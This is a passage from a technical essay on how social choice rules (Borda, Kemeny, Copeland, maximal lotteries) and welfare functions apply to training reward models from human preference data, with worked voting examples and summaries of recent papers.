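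The "voters" in a dataset may also be the different instructions given to its labellers. Anthropic released a dataset in which some labels record which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. Siththaranjan's group trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4 per cent of the prompts, the one trained only on harmlessness for 3.7 per cent, and the one trained on both for 25.1 per cent. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions, so neither part of the data is sufficient alone.

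Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response and rank responses by a value near the bottom of that range. In the better of two versions, this reduced the rate from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Predicting a range was not enough by itself, since ranking by its average gave a rate of 32.1 per cent. The improvement came from a different ethical choice, to give more weight to whichever standard a response meets least well. These results come from testing reward models on one dataset, not finished chatbots.

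People can also exploit the Borda count. If two of A's three supporters falsely put B last, the counts become 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore warn that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

### When the reward depends on features

A working reward model cannot fit a separate score for each response, because it has to score responses that nobody has compared. Procaccia and colleagues point out that a language model often generates a pair of responses just before an annotator sees them, so a response may appear in only one comparison. The reward model must therefore generalise from features, which creates a problem that the plain Borda count does not have.

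Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response is a vector of features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each voter ranks responses by her own weighted sum of these features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that aligning a model with people's preferences takes this form whenever such weighted sums can represent their utilities.

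When a voter prefers *a* to *b*, the loss for her vote is ℓ(*x*), where *x* is the reward of *b* minus the reward of *a*, so *x* is positive when the reward wrongly ranks *b* above *a* for her. The theorem requires that ℓ fall below ℓ(0) somewhere and that it be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex (convex with no straight stretches in its graph). The logistic loss qualifies, as do the exponential loss and the hinge loss, which is zero up to a point and then rises in a straight line. For every such loss, there are ballots on which the linear reward that minimizes the total loss violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even if every voter submits a complete ranking and all pairs count equally.

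The proof starts with three responses whose feature vectors are (2, 1) for *a*, (1, 1) for *b* and (0, 0) for *c*. Sixty per cent of voters rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, and the rest rank them in the opposite order. The scores that minimise the logistic loss are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. Only the weights (0.27, 0) produce these scores, so the second feature gets no weight.

Next, Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of each response. The copy of *c*, *c*′, lies a tiny distance from it in the direction (−1, 0.1). Suppose the majority's weights are (1, 20) and the minority's are (−1, 0), which fit the original ballots. Both groups then prefer *c*′ to *c*, the majority for its slightly higher second feature and the minority for its slightly lower first feature. But the fitted weights, (0.27, 0), give *c*′ a lower reward than *c*, and copies close enough to the originals hardly change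 the fit. The trained reward therefore ranks *c* above *c*′, although every voter prefers *c*′. It also differs from the majority's complete ranking, which violates pairwise majority consistency.

The disputed comparisons between distant responses determine the weights, and a unanimous preference between two similar responses affects the loss too little to change them. Minimizing an exact count of disagreements, as the Kemeny rule does, does not solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues show that this rule, when restricted to rankings that a linear reward can produce, satisfies pairwise majority consistency but can still violate Pareto optimality.

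### A repair based on the Copeland rule

One can also train on the majority's verdict for each pair instead of the individual votes. Ge and colleagues prove that this restores pairwise majority consistency for essentially any nondecreasing loss, if some linear reward can produce the majority ranking. It does not restore Pareto optimality, which every linear rule that uses only majority verdicts must violate on some ballots.

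The proof uses nine responses with four features each. One response, *c*\*, beats all the others by majority, but it lies so far inside the cluster formed by the rest that no linear reward, which is a weighted sum of the features, can rank it first. For each response that the rule might choose instead, there is a set of five ballots that produces the same majority verdicts and on which every voter prefers *c*\* to that response. A rule that uses only the verdicts gives the same result for all these sets, so on at least one of them it chooses a response that every voter ranks below *c*\*.

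Ge's group therefore adds information about unanimous preferences, in a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Such rankings always exist, because each voter's own ranking meets both conditions. Among the responses that can come first in one of these rankings, the rule picks the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills each later place the same way, keeping the earlier choices fixed.

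The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also puts a response first if more than half the voters do, and a winning response cannot lose because a voter ranks it higher. The computation is manageable because, for each place in the ranking, a computer tests each remaining response by solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that it can solve quickly. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses, so a thousand responses could require about half a million.

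The need for data is a greater obstacle. For every pair, the rule requires knowing which option the majority prefers and whether voters are unanimous, but a typical dataset contains only a few comparisons per person. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information by sampling, or by fitting weights for each voter and inferring her complete ranking. Errors in those estimates would weaken the guarantees. The procedure also searches over rankings, so it does not fit into ordinary training by gradient descent.

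The rule also has an ethical drawback, because it violates separability, the axiom that if two groups of voters separately produce the same ranking, their combined ballots should produce it too. In an example with seven options, a group of five and a group of three both get a ranking with *a* first and *b* second, but when the groups vote together, *b* overtakes *a*. The ordinary Copeland rule also violates separability. The Kemeny rule satisfies it even when restricted to linear rewards, but not if the designer also requires the rule to respect unanimous preferences.

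Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing reward models. Unanimity among thousands of annotators is also rare, so a rule that occasionally overrides a unanimous preference may do little harm. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that Pareto optimality matters more when a developer trains on a few written principles and treats each principle as a voter. A violation could then give the higher reward to a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than the alternative.

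### More flexible models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible model is not enough by itself. They first consider polynomials, which can include squares and products of features up to some fixed degree. For any degree and any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero, they construct ballots on which the best polynomial reward violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The construction needs only two features and three voters.

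The construction places the responses so that the negative of the sum of the two features is the only polynomial of the permitted degree that gives exactly the best possible scores. It then adds a near-copy of one response, with slightly more of both features. Two voters care only about the first feature and one cares only about the second, so all three prefer the copy. The fitted reward still falls as the features rise, so it ranks the copy below the original.

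The number of responses in the construction grows with the degree, from eight at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10. For any given set of responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can assign each response any score, and the unanimity problem disappears. So the theorem shows that no fixed degree is safe for all datasets, but it does not show that violations are common with a flexible model and a given dataset.

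Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer, a single stage of calculation between the features and the reward. The result holds for any fixed number of units in that layer, from two upwards, as long as the network's parameters stay within a suitable finite limit. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

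Their one-voter example shows how a limit on the parameters can cause the problem. The voter's weights are (0.5, 1), and the three responses are at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). By her weights, these are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she prefers the third response to the second. The reward is a weighted sum whose weight vector must have length 1.

The logistic loss is lowest when the weights are about (0.998, 0.055). The rewards are then 0.998, 0 and −0.094, so the third response ranks below the second, although the only voter prefers the third. The total loss is 1.34, compared with 1.68 for an arrow of length 1 in the voter's own direction. Moving from her direction to the optimum reduces the loss on the two comparisons with the first response by 0.40 and increases the loss on the comparison between the two similar responses by only 0.07.

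If the permitted length is 10 instead of 1, the best weights are about (4.0, 9.2) and rank all three responses correctly. The two comparisons with the distant response then have such large margins that widening them hardly reduces the loss, so the remaining comparison can influence the direction of the weights. With several voters, disagreement can still keep the weights small.

The imbalance in this example comes from the data. Hollender and Kraiczy show that if comparisons are evenly spread and of equal length, the best reward satisfies Pareto optimality for every possible comparison, including those absent from the data. Their result requires linear voters and rewards, at least two voters with different directions, and a loss that is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and increasing at zero.

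The proof uses the symmetry of the data, which makes each voter's loss depend only on the length of the reward vector and its angle to the voter's own vector. For a given length, the loss falls as the angle narrows. If the reward gets a unanimous preference wrong, its vector can be rotated towards that preference, without changing its length, so that it moves closer to every voter's vector. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original reward did not minimise the loss.

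Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the lengths of the differences vary with direction, and Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two groups of voters. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Even coverage is harder to achieve, and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

Pairwise majority consistency still fails on this ideal dataset if the loss is strictly convex. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. Suppose 51 per cent of voters share one set of weights and 49 per cent share another. The axiom requires the reward to follow the larger group completely, and to switch completely to the other group if two per cent of voters change sides. A designer might prefer a reward between the two that shifts gradually with opinion. Someone who believes in majority rule would reply that elections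 also switch completely when a few voters change the majority.

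## Smooth substitutes for majority rules

On the five ballots about the empty plot, the logistic loss puts B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the other options. A designer who believes in majority rule needs a different loss. The Kemeny rule looks like a natural model because it adds up disagreements over pairs of options, much as a training loss adds up terms over recorded comparisons.

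### What the Kemeny rule guarantees

The best-known argument for the Kemeny rule comes from Young and Levenglick's *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977), which became a journal article in 1978. They note that the Borda count, like every method that scores options by their positions on the ballots, can fail to select a Condorcet winner. Scoring methods satisfy consistency, also called reinforcement, which extends separability to rules that may return several tied rankings. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) defines consistency as the requirement that, when two groups' ballots are combined, the rule returns exactly the rankings that the groups' separate results have in common, if there are any. Young and Levenglick showed that consistency is compatible with Condorcet's principle, and that only the Kemeny rule satisfies both while treating all options alike.

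*The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) gives this theorem's axioms as neutrality (treating all options alike), reinforcement and a Condorcet axiom. The abstract of the 1977 report adds the Pareto property and says that consistency and the Condorcet principle must be "suitably interpreted". The theorem applies only to rules that return whole rankings. Young and Levenglick also proved that no rule that returns only a winner can satisfy reinforcement and always choose the Condorcet winner, as *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) explains.

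Two streets of neighbours voting on plans A, B and C show the difference. On the first street, five people rank the plans A, C, B, four rank them C, B, A, and four rank them B, A, C. The Kemeny ranking is A, C, B. On the second, six people rank them A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A, so the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C. Both streets choose A. But when they vote together, B wins, beating A by 12 votes to 11 and C by 14 to 9. This doesn't violate the axiom for rankings, because the two streets produced different rankings. A designer who needs only a winner therefore cannot rely on the theorem for consistency between groups.

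The practical objection to the Kemeny rule is that finding the best ranking is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from majority cycles, because the rule must break every cycle by overturning the set of majorities with the smallest total margin. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) lists several kinds of electorate for which the problem is easy, including those whose voters all place the options along the same line and like an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction.

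A designer with a short, fixed list of options can also compute the exact Kemeny ranking, even when the number of possible rankings is huge. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) ranks 16 candidates, treats each game as a voter, and cites the 21 trillion possible orders as a reason to use a smooth substitute. But the disagreements that an option adds depend only on which options are above it, whatever their order. A computer can therefore find the best order for each small set and build up to larger ones, and 16 options have only 65,536 subsets. A substitute becomes useful when the list is long, or when a network must also score options that nobody has compared.

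### Why a convex loss cannot guarantee the Kemeny ranking

A convex loss would be the safest substitute, because training could not get stuck at an inferior optimum. A loss is calibrated for a criterion if pushing the loss towards its minimum always pushes the criterion towards its best value. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, prove that minimising pairwise disagreement is NP-hard and infer that most convex losses cannot be calibrated for it. Computers can minimise most convex functions quickly, so a calibrated loss of this kind would give a fast method for an NP-hard problem.

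This inference assumes that no fast method exists, which nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved. Two years later, in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari removed the assumption. Using only three options, they proved that no convex function of the scores is calibrated for pairwise disagreement.

A version of an example from Calauzènes and colleagues has four records. One ranks X, Y, Z in that order, and the other three only rank Z above X. The rankings Y, Z, X and Z, X, Y each disagree with the records twice, and every other ranking disagrees at least three times. The researchers show that a calibrated loss must come close to its minimum on scores that produce each of the two best rankings. If the loss is convex, it must also be close to its minimum everywhere on the straight line between those scores. Y starts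 above Z and ends below it, so the two are level somewhere on the line. Z is above X at both ends, and therefore all along the line, so X is below both Y and Z where they are level. A tiny change in the scores there can produce the ranking Z, Y, X, which is not one of the best two, so the loss can be nearly minimal on a wrong ranking.

Duchi and colleagues also found failures on data that contain no cycle. They define a low-noise case in which, if X beats Y by some margin and Y beats Z by another, X beats Z by at least the sum of the two. They prove that even here, every convex loss in a common family fails on some dataset. These losses sum a convex function of the score difference over the recorded preferences, giving each preference a weight that depends on its strength. *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2012) extends the result to weaker assumptions.

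One of their proofs uses data equivalent to a hundred comparisons. X beats Y in all 25 of their meetings and beats Z in 50 out of 74, and Y beats Z in their only meeting, so the majority order is X, Y, Z. The logistic loss gives X a score of 0, Z about −0.79 and Y about −3.26. It puts Y last because it weighs Y's 25 defeats by X together with its single win over Z. If every pair had met equally often, the low-noise condition would be enough for the Borda count, and so for the logistic loss, to find the majority order.

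Duchi's group proposes a linear loss instead, with a penalty that keeps the scores finite. It ranks options by total wins minus total losses. On the hundred comparisons, the totals are 51 for X, −24 for Y and −27 for Z, which is the right order. On the neighbours' five ballots, they are 2 for A, 4 for B and −6 for C, so B wins again. These theorems concern guarantees over all possible data, so a convex loss may still do well on a particular dataset. A designer who wants the guarantee has to accept a loss with local optima that are worse than the global one.

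### The smooth Kemeny loss

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) introduced the smooth Kemeny loss to rank game-playing programs and human players, treating each game's result as a vote. In January 2026, An, Nakshbandi and Du proposed the same formula for reward models without citing that work.

Let *m*(*a*, *b*) be the share of voters who prefer *a* to *b* minus the share who prefer *b* to *a*. Averaged over voters, the loss on this pair is

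½ − *m*(*a*, *b*) × [σ((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/τ) − ½],

where *r* is the score and τ the temperature. A Condorcet winner has a positive *m* against every rival, so raising its score always lowers the loss. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that if the scores must stay within a fixed range, the Condorcet winner has the highest permitted score at every global optimum. The limit is necessary because otherwise the loss could keep falling as the scores spread apart.

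On the five ballots, with scores between 0 and 10 and a temperature of 1, the optimum gives A a score of 10, B about 5.8 and C zero. If the range is only 0 to 2, A and B both get 2. The theorem guarantees the Condorcet winner the top score, but another option can share it. A designer should therefore make the range wide compared with the temperature.

An and colleagues consider a series of temperatures falling to zero and assume that training finds the exact optimum at each one. They prove that if the parameters approach a limit at which no compared options are tied, the scores at that limit give a ranking with the fewest expected disagreements of any the model can produce. This is the Kemeny ranking if the model is flexible enough and the data cover all pairs equally.

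Unequal coverage is less of a problem here than with the logistic loss. If some ranking agrees with every majority, it has the fewest disagreements however often each pair appears, so extra comparisons of A with B cannot change the neighbours' result. Coverage matters when there is a majority cycle, because the rule tends to overturn majorities on pairs with few comparisons.

Training can still go wrong, because the loss is not convex. When all scores are equal, every sigmoid has the same slope, so the first step moves each option in proportion to its wins minus its losses, which puts the options in Borda order. With a temperature of 1 and a step size of 0.3, B leads A for the first few dozen steps on the five ballots before A overtakes it. A designer who stops early, or uses a temperature so high that the scores stay in the middle of the sigmoid, will get the Borda winner, which the loss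 was designed to avoid.

Lanctot and colleagues tested the same five ballots with different labels. Using the neighbours' labels, gradient descent on the smooth loss reached the ranking A, B, C every time. They also tried a convex alternative, the Fenchel-Young loss, which adds random noise to the scores and penalises each option by how many places it is out of position. Gradient descent on this loss is certain to reach the optimum, but the optimum puts B first.

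They then ran gradient descent on 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, an archive of real election, sports and other preference data. For sets with up to 500 options, training put the Condorcet winner first in 92 to 100 per cent of cases where one existed, depending on the number of options. Above 500 options, the figure fell to 56 per cent. Every global optimum gives the Condorcet winner the top score, so most of these misses must be failures of training. For sets with up to ten options, the researchers could compute the exact Kemeny ranking. The trained rankings ordered at most 4.3 per cent of pairs differently on average, and that worst average, for six options, amounts to less than one of the 15 pairs. The smooth loss is therefore a good approximation for short lists, but the claim in *Modular Discovery* that it "resolves this intractability" is too strong.

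Most real datasets are sparse. In simulated four-player contests among 20 players, the smooth loss came closest to the true ranking when at least 59 per cent of the pairs had never met. Lanctot and colleagues also ranked 52,958 people using 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. On games held back from training, the smooth Kemeny ranking got an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs per game wrong, compared with 8.34 for Elo, the chess rating system based on a version of the Bradley-Terry model. The convex Fenchel-Young loss did slightly better than both, at 8.05. Guessing would get 10.5 wrong.

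Testing how accurately a rule predicts results makes sense when a true ranking exists and votes are noisy evidence of it. In that case, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely true ranking under a model that goes back to Condorcet. When neighbours disagree about a plot of land because they want different things, predictive accuracy is no reason to prefer one rule over another.

### Does the soft Copeland loss follow the Copeland rule?

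An and colleagues offer a second loss for designers who want to count majority wins and ignore their size. It first turns the score difference Δ into a number between −1 and 1:

*s*(Δ) = tanh(β[σ(Δ/τ) − ½]).

The tanh function is another S-shaped curve, and a larger β makes *s* level off sooner. If a voter prefers *a* to *b*, her vote adds −*s*(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ² to the loss, where Δ = *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*). The second term is the penalty on large margins, with strength λ.

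An and colleagues support the link to the Copeland rule with two theorems. The first shows that, for a single pair of options, the best score difference is finite and favours the majority's choice. The logistic loss has the same property when votes are divided, so the theorem gives little information about how a loss ranks three or more options.

The second theorem keeps the fitted scores fixed and averages *s* over an option's rivals. As β grows and then τ falls to zero, this average approaches the option's wins minus its losses, suitably scaled. But a win here means having a higher fitted score than a rival, whatever the voters prefer. If five options are ranked without ties, the top one always has four wins and no losses. The theorem therefore holds for every possible ranking and cannot show that training will pick the voters' Copeland winner.

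The following is an original calculation, not a result from their paper. Averaged over voters, the soft Copeland loss on a pair is

−*m*(*a*, *b*) × *s*(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) + (λ/2)(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))².

As the smoothing and the penalty vanish, *s* becomes +1 if *a* is ahead and −1 if *b* is. Minimising the total then maximises the sum of the majority margins that the ranking respects minus the sum of those it overturns, which is the objective of the Kemeny rule. A margin of nine counts nine times as much as a margin of one, whereas the Copeland rule counts them equally.

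Eleven voters and five options are enough to separate the two rules:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | *e*, *a*, *c*, *d*, *b* |
| 4 | *b*, *d*, *c*, *e*, *a* |
| 1 | *b*, *c*, *e*, *d*, *a* |
| 1 | *a*, *d*, *b*, *c*, *e* |

Option *a* beats *b*, *c* and *d* by six votes to five and loses to *e* by ten to one. Its three wins and one loss give it a Copeland score of +2, and no other option scores above 0. Among the rest, *b* beats *c* and *e*, *c* beats *d* and *e*, *d* beats *b*, and *e* beats *d*, all by six to five.

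Any ranking with *a* first gains 3 from *a*'s narrow wins and loses 9 by overturning the majority for *e* over *a*. The other six pairs can add at most 4, because *b*, *c* and *d* form a cycle, so the total is at most −2. If *a* and *e* tie for first place, the total is at most 9. The maximum is 12, which six rankings reach, including *b*, *c*, *e*, *a*, *d*. All six begin with *b*, *c* or *e*. With a weak enough penalty, the optimum of the soft Copeland loss therefore cannot put the Copeland winner first, even in a tie with *e*.

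A strong penalty does not help, because it keeps the scores close together, where *s* is nearly a straight line. The optimum then ranks options by the sum of their margins, as the Borda count does, which puts *e* first and *a* last on these ballots. So the soft Copeland loss behaves like the Borda count when the penalty is strong and like the Kemeny rule when smoothing and penalty are both weak. The January 2026 version of the paper does not discuss this problem.

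The loss favours an option with one large victory over an option with more victories, which is an unintended normative bias for someone who chose the Copeland rule on principle. Training with the ordinary logistic loss on majority verdicts alone corrects this, and puts *a* first if every option has its own score. This requires enough votes on each pair to determine the verdict.

An and colleagues tested their losses on artificial preferences over 5, 7 and 9 options, with a separate score for each option. They generated preferences with a clear order of utility, a sharper order, near-ties or majority cycles. They varied each loss's settings and checked whether the top option was the Copeland winner and how far the ranking was from the Kemeny ranking. They report that soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the logistic loss did, and that soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland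 winner when majorities were stable but was erratic in near-ties.

These tests were unlikely to expose the problem, because when preferences follow an order of utility, the best option is normally a Condorcet winner, and the Copeland and Kemeny rules both choose it. An and colleagues also report that the logistic loss stayed far from the Kemeny ranking in all four settings, which is puzzling. If an option's share of votes rises with its advantage in utility and the data cover all pairs equally, the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rankings are the same, and the logistic loss should find that shared ranking. Unequal sampling or incomplete training could explain the gap.

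In a second experiment, each comparison came from one of several hidden groups with different utilities. The logistic loss often missed the Condorcet winner, while soft Kemeny always found it and soft Copeland usually did. This agrees with the theory, since the Borda winner can differ from the Condorcet winner when groups are mixed. The experiment gives no reason to prefer soft Copeland to soft Kemeny.

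### Maximal lotteries

When majorities form a cycle, any option a rule picks will lose to another in a head-to-head vote. A designer can instead give each option a probability of winning. The mathematician Peter Fishburn studied such a rule, the maximal lottery, in 1984.

The rule treats the election as a game between two players, who each name an option. The first player's payoff is the number of voters who prefer her option minus the number who prefer the other player's. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing options at random that, on average, does at least as well as any opponent. A theorem by John von Neumann guarantees that one exists, and a linear program can find it. Allowing lotteries therefore turns a search over rankings into a convex problem.

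If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, so the neighbours get A. If one of A's supporters switches to the ranking C, A, B, the neighbours' preferences form a Condorcet cycle, and the lottery gives A a probability of 60 per cent and B and C 20 per cent each. Against an opponent who always names B, the lottery gains 0.6 × 1 from A's one-vote lead over B and loses 0.2 × 3 from C's three-vote deficit, so it breaks even. It also breaks even against one who always names A or always names C.

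Adding an exact copy of an option leaves the other options' chances unchanged. If someone submits plan A twice under different names, the two versions can share A's 60 per cent. The lottery also never chooses an option if every voter prefers the same alternative to it, because that alternative does at least as well against every rival and beats the option outright.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the same idea to language models. It learns a model of how often people prefer one response to another, then uses it to look for a language model whose responses people would prefer at least half the time to those of any competitor. Hollender and Kraiczy note that the solution is a maximal lottery, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero and colleagues, 2025) makes this connection explicit. A language model already draws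 its responses at random, so it can carry out the lottery without an extra device.

The guarantee disappears if the developer later makes the model always give its most probable response. In the neighbours' cycle, that response would be A every time, although a majority prefers C to A. Training is also more complicated than minimising a loss, because two players who both follow their gradients in a game with cycles can circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

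### Strength of preference

A maximal lottery depends only on how many people prefer each option, so it can choose an outcome with low average welfare. Distortion measures this risk as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare a method delivers. An and colleagues cite Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), who use distortion to compare alignment methods and find a sharp difference between standard reward-based training and Nash learning.

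An example shows where distortion comes from. Three residents value plan A at 0.2 and plan B at 0.1, while two others value A at 0 and B at 1. Average welfare is 0.12 under A and 0.46 under B, almost four times as much. If all five vote for the plan they prefer, A wins by three to two and the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty.

The problem can be smaller when people don't always choose the option they prefer. Suppose each resident's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with her score for each plan equal to five times its value to her. The three residents who slightly prefer A then choose it only 62 per cent of the time, while the other two almost always choose B. A gets about 38 per cent of the votes, and B wins. If the multiplier is 50 instead, the three residents almost always choose A, which wins with about 60 per cent. The vote shares contain information about strength of preference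 only if people with weak preferences sometimes choose the other option.

### The ethical cost of choosing by lottery

A maximal lottery randomises only when there is a cycle or a tie. If 51 per cent of voters prefer A to every alternative, A is certain to win, however strongly the other 49 per cent object. A designer who wants minorities to have a proportional chance could instead draw one ballot at random and follow it, which would give the five neighbours a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B.

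In a cycle, whichever alternative wins, a majority prefers another. On the eleven ballots, the maximal lottery gives *b* a probability of 35 per cent, *d* 29 per cent, *c* 23 per cent, *e* 10 per cent and *a* 3 per cent. *d* gets the second-highest probability although it has the lowest Copeland score and loses to three of its four rivals, while *a*, the Copeland winner, gets the lowest. The lottery is balanced before the draw, but that may seem a poor justification to someone who has to live with *d*.

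As with the coin toss for the house, whether maximin favours the lottery depends on when we measure welfare. In the neighbours' cycle, suppose a first choice is worth 2 points, a second 1 and a third 0. Before the draw, the lottery gives the two people who put A last an expected 0.6 points each, and nobody expects less, whereas choosing any plan outright leaves someone with 0. After the draw, someone gets 0 whichever plan wins.

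Whether the lottery is repeated also matters. A language model answers similar questions many times, so over a long period people receive each answer about as often as the lottery intends. But two people who ask the same question may get different answers, which is hard to defend if the question is about eligibility for a benefit. The neighbours will build on their plot only once, so no later draw will compensate those who lose. They would also need a draw that everyone can check, since whoever runs an unobserved lottery can choose the winner.

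## Smoothing the protection of the worst-off

Majority rules use only information about which options people prefer. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off also needs to know how well off each person would be under each option, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Maximin uses only the lowest of these welfare levels for each option. The usual smooth substitutes use all of them and are welfare functions that economists have studied since the 1970s.

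### Maximin and leximin

Suppose Ann's welfare is 1 and Ben's is either 5 or 9. Maximin treats the outcomes (1, 5) and (1, 9) as equally good because the worst-off person has 1 in both. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the worst-off people first, then the next worst-off if those are equally well off, and so on. It ranks (1, 9) above (1, 5), but it ranks (1.01, 1.01) above both.

The minimum is a continuous score, since a small change in anyone's welfare changes the minimum by at most that amount. Leximin is another case of strict priority, like safety before comfort, and no continuous score can reproduce it. Such a score would have to rank (1, 9) above (1, 5), and (1 + ε, 5) above (1, 9) for every positive ε. But as ε shrinks to zero, the score of (1 + ε, 5) would approach the score of (1, 5), so for small enough ε it would fall below the score of (1, 9).

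A smooth objective must therefore disagree with leximin somewhere. Some continuous compromises also violate the Pigou-Dalton principle, a much weaker fairness requirement that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one should not lower social welfare. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes a series of continuous welfare functions that violate this principle but satisfy a weaker version of it. The two families of functions below always satisfy the full principle.

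### The Kolm-Pollak and Atkinson forms

The soft minimum in its earlier form adds up one exponential per person. If the designer averages them instead, the formula becomes

−(1/α) ln[(*e*^(−α*u*₁) + … + *e*^(−α*u*ₙ))/*n*],

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the welfare levels and α is the sharpness, or one divided by the temperature. Economists know this as the Kolm-Pollak form. It approaches the average as α falls to zero and the minimum as α grows. For a fixed population, averaging does not affect the ranking of outcomes. It matters when the number of people varies, because the version with a plain sum gives ten people at welfare 2 a lower score than two people at welfare 2.

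The other common choice is a power mean, known as the Atkinson form:

[(*u*₁^*p* + … + *u*ₙ^*p*)/*n*]^(1/*p*).

The power mean with exponent *p* requires positive welfare levels. It equals the ordinary average when *p* = 1 and approaches the minimum as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Economists usually report 1 − *p*, which they call the coefficient of inequality aversion.

*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2024) describes how the two forms respond to a change of measurement. If everyone gains the same amount, the Kolm-Pollak value rises by that amount, and if everyone's welfare doubles, the Atkinson value doubles. Neither form has the other's property, as the slopes for two people show.

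| Welfare levels | Weight on the worse-off person, Kolm-Pollak with sharpness 1 | Weight on the worse-off person, Atkinson with *p* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 7.4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 and 6 (units doubled) | 55 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 3 and 5 (2 added to each) | 7.4 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |

A team that switches from a five-point to a ten-point scale can therefore multiply the priority of the worse-off person by seven without intending to, unless it also halves the sharpness. With the Atkinson form, the danger comes from moving the scale's zero point. For example, relabelling a survey's answers from 1–5 to 3–7 cuts the worse-off person's weight from 9 to 2.8.

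The designer should choose the form based on which features of the numbers are meaningful. Money and hours have a natural zero, so the Atkinson form makes sense for them. Scores from a reward model have no natural zero, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. They can also be negative, which rules out a power mean. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) applies this reasoning to traffic control. It measures how much each participant saves relative to a reference cost, and derives the Atkinson form from a few axioms and a condition on which changes of measurement must leave the ranking unchanged. An inequality aversion of 0 gives the sum of the savings, and 1 gives the same ranking as their product.

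### A policy that sacrifices one person

Suppose ten people must choose between two policies. Policy X leaves one person at 1 and the other nine at 5. Policy Y leaves all ten at 2. Maximin ranks Y higher, because the worst-off person has 2 instead of 1. The Kolm-Pollak soft minimum gives Y a value of 2 at any sharpness, but the value it gives X depends on the sharpness.

| Sharpness | Value of X | Value of Y | Share of the gradient on X's worst-off person | Higher value |
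|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the average) | 4.60 | 2 | 10% | X |
| 1 | 3.15 | 2 | 86% | X |
| 2 | 2.15 | 2 | 99.7% | X |
| 3 | 1.77 | 2 | 99.99% | Y |
| 10 | 1.23 | 2 | almost 100% | Y |

The formula ranks Y above X only once the sharpness exceeds about 2.3. At a sharpness of 2, it still ranks X above Y, even though almost the whole gradient under policy X goes to the person at 1. This is possible because the gradient describes small changes from the current outcome, while the choice between X and Y depends on a large one. A designer who sees nearly all the weight on the worst-off person during training might therefore wrongly conclude that the mechanism follows maximin.

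Fleurbaey and Zambrano's work explains where the number 2.3 comes from. They start from perfect equality and ask how much one person may lose if others can gain without limit. Under the Kolm-Pollak form, the most that person may lose is ln 2/α when one other person gains and ln 3/α when two do. The same reasoning gives ln 10/α for nine. Compared with Y, policy X takes 1 unit from one person and gives 3 to each of the other nine. Once α exceeds ln 10, about 2.303, no gain to the nine can justify that loss. Below about 2.3, a gain of 3 each is enough. Raising the nine's welfare under X from 5 to 5 million would hardly change the value of α at which the ranking switches.

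When the sharpness is ln 10, the formula ranks outcomes by their total penalty, to which each person adds 10^(−*u*). Someone at level 1 adds 0.1 and someone at level 2 adds 0.01, so ten people at level 2 together add 0.1. Policy X has a total penalty of 0.10009 and policy Y has 0.1, so Y wins narrowly. If welfare comes only in whole numbers, this setting reproduces leximin exactly for ten people, because one person at any level adds as much as ten people at the next level up. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which relied on arbitrarily small differences.

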